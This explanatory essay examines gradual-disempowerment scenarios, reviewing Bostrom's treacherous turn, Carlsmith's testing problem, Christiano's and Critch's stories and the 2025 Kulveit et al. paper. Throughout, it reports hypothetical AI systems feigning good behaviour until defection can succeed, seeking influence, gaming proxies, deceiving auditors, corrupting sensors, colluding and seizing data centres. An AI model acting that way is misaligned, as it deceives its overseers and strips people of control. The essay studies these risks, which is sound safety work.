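# Gradual disempowerment scenarios in which no AI system ever chooses resistance

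## What a decisive defection moment is and what these scenarios deny

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps, without artificial intelligence (AI) seizing power. The term comes from an early 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and several other writers have described similar processes. In these accounts, people hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems do the job better or more cheaply, and because people who don't will fall behind competitors who do. The AI systems need not rebel, deceive anyone or want power.

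Most of the vocabulary of AI risk comes from an older and better-known picture in which AI systems turn against people on purpose. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. It is power-seeking if it tries to gain or keep control over resources, people or its own operation beyond what the task allows. Defection means that an AI system knowingly acts against the people it should serve, for instance by refusing correction or seizing resources. In a takeover, AI systems gain control against human will, by force, fraud or sabotage. A system can be misaligned without doing any of these other things. For example, a customer-service program that flatters callers because flattery earned good ratings in training is misaligned, but it is not trying to control anything.

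### The standard takeover story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover story its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), reconstructs the argument from three premises. The first machine far more intelligent than people could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. It could have almost any final goal, since high intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. And almost any final goal would give it a reason to acquire resources, including those that people need to live.

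Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is his answer to critics who proposed keeping the machine in a closed environment, testing it in many simulated situations, and releasing it only after it had behaved well for long enough. A sufficiently intelligent machine with unfriendly goals would work out that friendly behaviour is the way to get released, so it would cooperate while it was weak and drop the pretence once human opposition could no longer stop it. Bostrom also describes less obvious versions, in which the machine might conceal some of its abilities, or even accept its own destruction because it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals.

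This story depends on the decisive defection moment, the first time at which defection by AI systems would succeed and people could not reverse it. Until then, people can catch a rebellious system and correct it or switch it off. The moment can arrive even if no system ever tries to defect.

### Why good behaviour in tests may mislead

If a system has reason to behave well for as long as defection would fail, its good behaviour during that time is weak evidence about what it will do later, and all safety testing happens during that time. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a system on safe inputs, meaning situations in which it could not cause a catastrophe whatever it did. They then rely on it to behave equally well on dangerous inputs, where an attempt to escape human control would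 have a real chance of success. They cannot test dangerous inputs directly, because a true test would give the system an actual opportunity to escape, and if it took that opportunity, they could not try again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call the two conditions Before and After. In their online supplement, they give the example of someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. It wouldn't show how he would treat a parliament once he commanded an army.

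Carlsmith has a Bob too, and this one points the other way. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also sometimes get a complex project right on the first try that puts lives at stake, as they did with the Moon landing. So the gap between test and reality is not fatal in itself. For Carlsmith it becomes serious because of five further difficulties:

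- People may be unable to judge whether a system's behaviour is good, even on safe inputs, when its actions are numerous and complicated.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still not know how to train it away.
- Some situations are out of reach for now. Nobody can observe how a system would act if it were much more intelligent than it is.
- The system may be working against the people who test it.
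- Its internal processes are hard to understand.

The number of safe inputs also shrinks as systems improve. For example, a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run at all on computers with ordinary security.

Danaher objects that Bostrom's treacherous turn resembles an argument some theists make. They hold that apparently pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so they refuse to count any suffering as evidence against God. Similarly, if every good test result might be part of a plan too long and too clever for people to detect, no number of good results can reassure anyone. Danaher leaves open whether this reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people one more reason to fear such machines. Carlsmith's version is less exposed to the objection, because Carlsmith expects researchers to learn a great deal from tests. They can run one AI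 system through an enormous range of safe situations, change one condition at a time, and repeat this throughout training, which no psychologist can do with a person.

An alignment researcher raised a more practical objection in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, denying that there would be a single "Game Day". Companies release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and with somewhat more freedom to act than the last. The researcher argued that if a tendency to pursue hidden goals were developing, it would cause failures of growing size well before any model could threaten the world. For the feared scenario to come true, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

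Opponents answered that lessons from small failures help only if they carry over to a system that knows it can win, and that an intelligent system would avoid giving itself away early. One of them allowed that a system with perhaps a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AI systems to come later, and that people would then get a warning.

The objection makes a complete surprise less likely, but the last step still leads into conditions that nobody has tested. The researcher who raised the objection also conceded that once a variety of AI models are deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if they all turned malicious at the same time.

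### Handing over control without a fight

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives a small example of how people could lose control to AI systems that never turn malicious. Hammer Co., a hammer manufacturer, employs line workers, managers, and people for supply, marketing and accounts. Then a technology company starts selling Hammer Bots, robots that make hammers much faster than people do, along with AI agents that can run the business side with little oversight. The chief executive of Hammer Co. has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anybody. But a competitor buys the bots, and most customers just want the cheapest hammer. Hammer Co. has to buy them too or close, so the chief executive replaces the whole staff, including the managers.

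Nobody in the example wanted people to stop running factories. The chief executive wanted the firm to survive, the customers wanted cheap hammers, and the bots made hammers. The loss also reinforces itself. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and then depend on the machines to repair themselves. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, said that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". This would not be a takeover in the stricter sense, because it involves no force, fraud or sabotage.

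*Gradual disempowerment* (2025), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the same process in companies and governments. The first people to adopt AI benefit from it. A financial firm's trading systems beat human traders, and politicians with AI advisers win elections, so their competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company board overrules its AI systems and the share price falls, because the systems had the better strategy. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs emerge only late in the process that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people. The systems are somewhat misaligned, but they follow directions throughout.

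Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and could be over within not that many years. People disagree about how bad the result would be. 80,000 Hours lists as counterarguments that well-behaved AI systems might help people solve the problem, and that without scheming AI the damage might fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

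Disempowerment of people in general differs from power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most lose it. Power is concentrated if the owners of the company behind the Hammer Bots still decide what the bots do, but if they merely approve whatever their systems propose, they have lost control along with everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025) includes a fictional case, set from 2029 to 2035, in which the US government puts all AI development under one council and the company Apex AI supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By the end, the executives of Apex and one other company could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because their AI systems have already tilted thousands of small decisions their way. Apex's systems deceive the rest of the council on the company's behalf, so a scenario without an AI rebellion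 can still include dishonest AI.

### Three separate claims

Descriptions of gradual disempowerment often run three claims together:

(a) No AI system chooses to resist.

(b) No single event settles the outcome.

(c) There is never a stage at which defection would newly succeed.

The sections that follow test each account against all three.

"Chooses" in claim (a) has a fairly precise meaning. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith says that deliberate power-seeking requires an AI system to compare plans by some criterion, include a plan for escaping human control among them, and act on the plan that comes out best. Claim (a) is therefore true both of a system that never considers a plan to escape and of one that considers such a plan and rejects it.

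Claims (a) and (b) are about what happens, while claim (c) is about what would happen if AI systems defected. A peaceful history cannot establish claim (c), just as years without a theft cannot establish that the lock on a bank vault works.

Suppose that every firm follows Hammer Co., including the power companies, the banks and the manufacturers of the bots, and that police forces and armies do the same. In the first year, a bot that refuses an order is only a nuisance, because the chief executive can switch it off and call back the old workers, who still live in town and know the trade. Twenty years later, hardly anyone knows the trade, and an order to switch off the machines has to pass through the machines. The bots have obeyed every instruction, so claim (a) holds. Claim (b) also holds, because the change came about through thousands of ordinary purchases, none of them decisive. But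 a general refusal by the bots would have failed in the first year and would succeed in the twentieth. Claim (c) is therefore false, because there was a decisive defection moment at some point in between, when a refusal first became able to succeed. Nobody noticed it because the bots kept obeying.

AI systems would not need a leader or a common plan to defect. Bostrom's story involves a single machine with a "decisive strategic advantage", which means it is strong enough to dominate the world by itself. Carlsmith treats this as the extreme case of a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in control only because AI systems do not choose to seek power, because active efforts to restrict their options succeed, or because of some mixture of the two. Several systems might act together or separately. For example, one company's model might stop obeying, and when people turn to another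 company's model for help, that model might stop obeying for unrelated reasons. Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid a single dominant machine, but that the default path to superintelligent AI agents leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

Claim (c) could still be true if people kept enough skill, spare capacity and control over the machinery to manage without AI. It could also be true if they gave the critical work to systems that cannot plan, or that have no aims beyond the next few minutes, because such systems could not carry out a large-scale defection. Carlsmith mentions both kinds of system as possible checks on more dangerous ones. Anyone who asserts claim (c) needs an argument of this sort. The Hammer Co. story does not contain one, and the spread of delegation in it counts against the claim.

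A single event, such as a parliament's vote to give an obedient AI system permanent command of the army, can also be decisive without any AI system resisting. And a decisive defection moment is different from a point of no return, the stage after which people could not regain influence even if they agreed to try. People could pass that point even with loyal machines, for instance if the population would starve during the years it took to relearn farming and manufacturing.

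If claim (c) is false, the gradual scenario has the same problem as safety tests. The bots built up most of their record of obedience in years when refusal would have failed, so it is no better as evidence than Bob's good conduct in the town. The bots may be entirely loyal. Whether they would gain anything by defecting depends on their goals and on what they already get by obeying. But by the twentieth year, the townspeople can't act on the answer.

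## Christiano's and Critch's stories of 2019 and 2021

The accounts published in 2025 descend from a few stories that AI safety researchers posted on LessWrong. Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* in 2019. Andrew Critch followed with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021, and Christiano added a second story a week later. Both imagined a world that uses AI almost everywhere, where people lose influence little by little, rather than one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. But the stories continue until people can no longer stop the machines, and in most of them the machines end up using force.

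### Getting what can be measured

In Christiano's first example, someone who wants a voter to support a particular candidate can try many messages and keep using the ones that work. But helping the voter find out whether that candidate would bring about the society they hope for can't be done by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing a person's wealth on paper and increasing their control over resources.

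Machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. It mostly means trying a lot of things and doing more of what works, as Christiano put it to a commenter, or considering a lot of things and picking the one most likely to work. To apply it to anything they care about, people have to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as profit or the number of complaints. The proxies do well at first and later come apart from the real aims:

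- Companies pursue profit. Eventually this mostly means manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Police forces bring down complaints and make people feel safer, in the end by hiding their own failures and intimidating those who complain.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and the laws increasingly work by making the problems harder to see.
- Investors try to change the world with their profits, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have done so.

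For a while, people notice such failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the system grows more complicated, this repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate it, and the systems that do it also pursue something measurable. By the end, any large attempt at reform is hindered by millions of systems, each optimising its own simple goal.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", he doubts that people would ever agree that things have gone wrong. They do get richer for some time. Many have a vague sense that something is wrong, but reform movements don't know what to change, and a state that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals can reasonably argue over whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

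Several commenters wondered what was new in this. Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was predicting a future catastrophe or describing the present. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a machine with general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that he was describing what would probably go wrong with the methods researchers actually use, and that AI need not have this weakness. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected people to solve the problem by default, because they would use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Shah's objection is central because the whimper scenario requires human judgement to fall steadily behind the systems people are meant to judge. Christiano asserts that this will happen but doesn't show that AI can't help people keep up.

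Claims (a) and (b) both fit the whimper scenario. The systems constantly manipulate and deceive people, but only because that improves the metrics, and the outcome does not depend on any one event. Christiano discusses whether AI systems could at some point defect successfully in his second part.

### Influence-seeking and the correlated failure

Christiano describes things that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once they appear in a large system, they can come to dominate it unless something competes with or suppresses them. He fears that training could accidentally produce AI systems like this.

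Training tries out a huge number of policies, which are ways of deciding what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that aims at influence and understands its situation will do the task well, because a system that does its task well gets more work and more trust. It will score as well as a policy that aims only to do the task, so developers can't tell the two apart by their scores.

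Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking would emerge. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve systems step by step, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it could seek influence competently. This did not fully reassure him, because if a capable system still had a slightly wrong idea of its goal, making it a little more influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as correcting the idea would. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would emerge almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

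Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, was one of the more hopeful commenters. He suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than simply doing the job, in which case developers who train systems to use less computation would partly remove it.

If AI systems came to seek influence, that behaviour would be hard to remove. When people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. People could build other systems to detect and suppress the influence-seekers, which Christiano compares to an immune system, but this works only as long as the detectors understand more than the systems they watch. When AI systems out-think people, people have to automate the detectors, and training could make some of those seek influence too.

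Early on, the influence-seekers gain influence mostly by being useful. They earn money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails spectacularly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People learn from these failures, but if they are good at stopping small ones early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into an expensive response.

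Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail at once. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an influence-seeking system can then gain more by controlling what is left after a collapse than by cooperating. Christiano expects the break to come at a time of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first be impossible. In this "bang", a few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes other systems into conditions they were not trained for, and frightened people cause further failures. Afterward, people face powerful systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

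Disempowerment could also happen quietly. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. They would panic and try to respond, but their response would have to go through the same systems that had failed to carry out the order.

Readers often remember Christiano's 2019 post for its whimper, but it also describes a decisive moment of defection and explains why defection would follow soon after it became possible. All three claims fail in the second part of the post, which is set in the same world as the first. In that world, the spread of automation under misleading proxies creates the conditions in which a general failure becomes unrecoverable.

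### Whether the systems would move together

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted this step. He argued that the most influential of these influence-seeking systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. Ngo compared them to heads of government. Even today, the world might be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders have no way to commit to a common plan.

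In the same discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai answered that a general breakdown doesn't need much coordination. Dai's example was China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time. Today's leaders, Dai argued, refrain mainly because a coup would not get them anything better than the power they already have. Dai also described how the bang might never come. Influence-seekers might expect to end up with most of the universe anyway and see no reason to "rock the boat". People would keep what little they had left for as long as it did not matter to anyone else, which Dai considered almost as bad. Claim (a) would then hold to the end, even though the AI systems were power-seeking throughout.

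Ngo remained unconvinced, and became less confident in the scenario after rereading the post a year later. The post seemed too vague about what the failing systems would do and whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure to make the failure permanent.

Christiano gave a fuller answer in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He imagines AI systems that run factories and data centres, write most code, carry out most trades and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people can't follow what happens in these fields. If one system misbehaves, the others can oppose it or alert people, so no system can expect to succeed by attempting a takeover alone, and they all behave well. If they could win by acting together, it becomes reasonable for each system to join a takeover if and only if it expects the others to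 join.

This leaves two stable situations, as in a human revolt or coup. In the first, every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel. In the second, no system fears rebelling because each expects the others to join. A war could push the world from the first to the second by making misbehaviour harder to notice. So could a cascade, in which a few odd failures make loss of control seem more likely and more systems join in. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer rebels it takes to start one. The systems don't need to have agreed on a plan, which answers much of Ngo's objection, though the argument still assumes that many systems have the same flaw at the same time. Christiano put the probability of the outcomes he described in the talk at "tens of percent" and not at "very likely".

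Christiano made two other remarks in the talk that bear on claim (c). He said that even his optimistic futures include a point at which AI systems acting together could take over, but people wait to reach it until they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try. He also warned about learning from small failures. If a system wrecks the server it runs on, developers will train it not to do that. The system may learn to behave well, or it may learn that misbehaviour is worthwhile only on a scale too large for people to correct.

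### Shulman's objection and the year after

Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, objected that the way Christiano told the 2019 story would make readers think it contained no robot armies seizing the world. On Shulman's reading, every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, and AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. The news site Vox had already misread the post in this way. Its article took the first part to be about human irrelevance, and took "influence" to mean the kind a persuasive person has over others.

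Christiano agreed about Vox and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he did not want to emphasize armies. He expected AI systems to succeed before they could win a straightforward war against a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win. Readers who pictured such a war might think that staying united would solve the problem, when it would only buy time. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force either way, and that Christiano's interest in how the world goes wrong may have kept him from describing the outcome clearly. Christiano conceded that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

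Christiano defended the first part separately. He argued that if developers train robots to act in ways that people would approve of after watching a video of the results, the robots would not kill people, since that would look terrible on video. But once society had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and nobody could see the problem without understanding facts beyond human comprehension. Shulman reminded Christiano that he had written about AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through stages at which a weaker AI system could spot hints of it, so the robots would earn low scores for trying. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but only at a late stage.

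The gap between the two parts could still be short in calendar time. Christiano agreed that "there is a robot takeover shortly later in objective time". He guessed "O(year)", meaning on the order of a year, because he expected AI to be driving very fast technical progress by then. He admitted that the first part of his post was misleading in this respect, especially its last sentence, which describes a future where civilisation has spread through the stars and human values are one weak force among many. He remarked that if machines have built a shell around the sun by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

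Christiano nevertheless wrote about those two years because they are the last period in which people could still do something. By the time robots are killing everyone, it is far too late. He thought a sensible person would blame the earlier point, when everything got out of control. He also thought that picturing killer robots makes the problem look too easy, because people look for an objective that would stop AI from killing everyone and feel safe when they find one.

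Christiano, who wrote the first well-known gradual story, thus regarded the gradual part as the run-up to a takeover. His estimate of a year was a guess in a comment thread, and it depends on very fast technical progress. But anyone who cites the whimper as a complete scenario leaves out the takeover he expected to follow.

Shulman also doubted that the in-between state could last, and thought the world would end up at one of the extremes. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they have already lost the power to undo such damage, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman could imagine one exception, a patchwork in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remains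 under human control. Another commenter replied that moderately aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, and that using them this way succeeds only if people can check the solutions. Critics raised the instability argument again in 2025, against newer scenarios.

### A takeover that no system had planned

Christiano's second story, of April 2021, leaves out the influence-seekers. He called it an "outer" alignment failure, meaning that the systems pursue the objective their developers trained them on, but this objective differs from what people want. Aligning AI is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse in this story than in his central forecast. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of the three.

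The story starts with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, choose investments, and design robots, drones and new AI systems. People are making a lot of money. The US defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, and its main concern is keeping the boom as fast in the United States as in China.

Soon people no longer understand what the robots in a factory are doing or why one design is better than another, so they can judge the plans that AI systems propose only by their results. Shareholders get their returns, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

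Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no real revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, provided the enemy corrupts the communications so that everything there still looks fine.

People respond sensibly by training the systems on how things look months later, with a heavy penalty if anyone discovers a fraud. They also audit the auditors and add satellites and more cameras, so that if one is corrupted, a hundred others can still capture what it misses. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later, and they become much more reliable.

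The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives decide what to delegate and get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

Then drones start to let their owners steal, kidnap and extort without being traced. New regulations solve this with more cameras and elaborate record-keeping, so somebody is always liable for the damage, but hardly anyone understands how the rules work. States also sign treaties that nobody fully understands, and they can tell that the treaties work because nobody is dying. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain which developments are dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't tell real warnings from false ones, because a sceptical auditor always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms they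 would understand, and a less sceptical one always finds that all is well.

By now, the systems would predict and prevent any catastrophe that the cameras would record, so the only catastrophes left are those that leave no record. The machines disable or corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with images of good news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

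These systems have the same goal throughout the story, which is for the reports to look good. For most of the story, the best way to achieve this is to keep people safe, but that changes when the systems become able to control all the evidence. None of them had been waiting for that chance. They don't need to be allies either, since many of them would be better off if people were deluded. Christiano supposed that they would compete all the time, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, and he had no firm view on whether they would coordinate explicitly.

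A commenter asked why an inspector system would not expose the plot and collect the reward. Christiano answered that the plan must not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch, perhaps because it relies on machines or computer systems whose behaviour they can't understand. He acknowledged that this was more pessimistic than his default view, and he thought it more likely that there would be time for AI systems to help solve the alignment problem first.

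Christiano's story is gradual until near the end, but it ends in a takeover by force. He writes that the ending does not surprise the experts in that world, who had long since lost any means of building a better check. The point of no return therefore comes well before the seizure, though the two would be easy to confuse in hindsight. Claim (a) holds until the last stage and then fails, since seizing data centres from their owners is defection. Nobody could have seen this coming from the systems' record of honest behaviour, because there was no hidden intention for a test to uncover.

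### The production web

Critch set out to describe how humanity could die out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause. In the main version of the story, software companies develop a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flow and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate nearly all their own work with it. Companies that don't use it fall behind.

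The most automated companies close deals faster and more inventively, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web", which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of its human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the paper trail they relied on.

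People receive large quantities of cheap goods, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies then no longer need to keep people content. Over time, they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

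Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries eventually relax theirs. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whoever carries out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group continues and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, said that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome of such a process better than the particular firms that fill them.

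In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop, like the one in a thermostat, because it corrects deviations. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business, as Hammer Co. would have. Realigning or shutting down a single company achieves little, because another will take its place. Critch credits an earlier account by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2016 about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people and gradually come to disregard human values. Critch also applies the idea to war, with an example in which two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if they detect an attack. A false alarm kills everyone, whether a machine launches the weapons or a human officer launches them on its advice.

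A reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes an unrealistically efficient economy. Large companies can often stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. That could slow the process considerably but would not obviously change its direction.

Of the three claims, (b) fits the production web best. Critch describes no decisive battle or vote, and the outcome builds up from ordinary business decisions. Claim (c) fails, as it does in the Hammer Co. example, because the companies have to keep people content at first but later don't. In the version with automated banks, governments find that they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Even claim (a) is doubtful, because somebody or something is defending the facilities. In the fastest version, which takes less than two years to reach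 this stage, armed drones visit heads of state to "encourage their compliance" with a deal on nuclear disarmament.

### Whether aligning each system is enough

Critch concluded that more researchers should study how AI systems and institutions bargain and cooperate, because making each AI system do what its owner wants would not stop the process. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Christiano replied that the systems in the story plainly did not do what their owners wanted.

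Christiano argued that an aligned firm would automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as they did, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds, and it would spend them as they wished. An aligned chief executive would tell the board if the world was heading for disaster, and if food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He considered the shareholders' ruin the main mystery of the story.

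Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound, just as multiplying a number by 0.9999 instead of 1 reduces it almost to zero after a million repetitions. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them, even after the chief executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano did not accept that such a system was nearly aligned. To him, a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further and further from what they want was a standard example of misalignment.

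They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Critch feared that firms which only accumulate resources would outcompete firms that also care about human lives. Christiano calculated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and he reinvests only 95%, his share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. This overstates the loss if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested. In that case his own wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and his share falls by less than a third. People could live very well on 5% of the income from such an economy. So a higher reinvestment rate alone would not push them out, and Critch's argument requires the ruthless firms to have some other advantage.

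Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example and was not convinced. He argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold it.

Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of states control most of the world's economic and military power, and that AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extinction would tell those states' leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. The leaders would be few enough to strike a bargain and strongly motivated to do so, as they have been in avoiding nuclear war. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.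 Critch put the chance of extinction this century through such a race to the bottom at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at around 3%.

Critch's production web story does not show that competition alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. The companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from early training, so the systems are misaligned before the worst of the competition begins. Shah judged that the story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the misalignment or the competition. Christiano conceded that many buyers would be reasonably happy with systems like Critch's, which perform well and keep the board satisfied, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe enough. He and Critch therefore expected companies to buy much the same flawed systems. They disagreed mainly about whether researchers should work on the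 systems or on the bargaining between their owners, and much the same dispute returned in 2025.

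## The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment": economy, culture and state

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people can lose control of their economy, culture and governments even if developers learn to make individual AI systems follow their intentions. Their view is close to that of Critch, who never agreed with Christiano on whether things could go badly wrong in a world where every AI system does what its owner wants. They presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

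"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the words "aligned" and "misaligned" for whole societal systems as well as for AI. An economy is aligned if it mostly rewards and produces what people want. Either kind of alignment can exist without the other. For example, a factory robot that follows its instructions perfectly is aligned, even if it works in an economy that has stopped making much for people.

### Six claims

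The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
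4. Some of the systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people end up disempowered, meaning that they can't command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the worst case, they can no longer keep themselves alive.

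Lorry drivers illustrate the difference between explicit and implicit control. They have some explicit control because they vote and shop like everyone else. They also have implicit control, whether or not they think about it, because supermarkets would soon run out of food if all the drivers stopped work. Ministers know this and try to keep them reasonably content, even in years without a strike or an election. If self-driving lorries replaced them, the drivers could still vote, but they would lose this implicit control because supermarkets would no longer depend on them.

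Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst of them needed farmers, soldiers and clerks. This left people some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, but AI could remove that limit.

The argument is hard to test because no society has ever managed without human labour. Nobody can measure how much of a government's decent behaviour comes from needing its people, and how much comes from laws, elections and the conscience of officials. If elections are the main reason, a country could automate nearly everything and still look after its citizens. The third claim therefore needs evidence that explicit control partly depends on implicit control, so that governments would listen less to voters they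 did not otherwise need. The best evidence comes from states funded mainly by oil.

### The economy

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of United States gross domestic product (GDP) at around 60% and consumer spending at around 70%. The figures overlap because people spend what they earn. Together they help explain why companies usually have to hire people or please them to make money.

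The consumer figure is about right. It was 67.8% in early 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The labour figure is now too high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The bureau's preliminary figure for the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0%, the lowest since its records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (5 November 2026).

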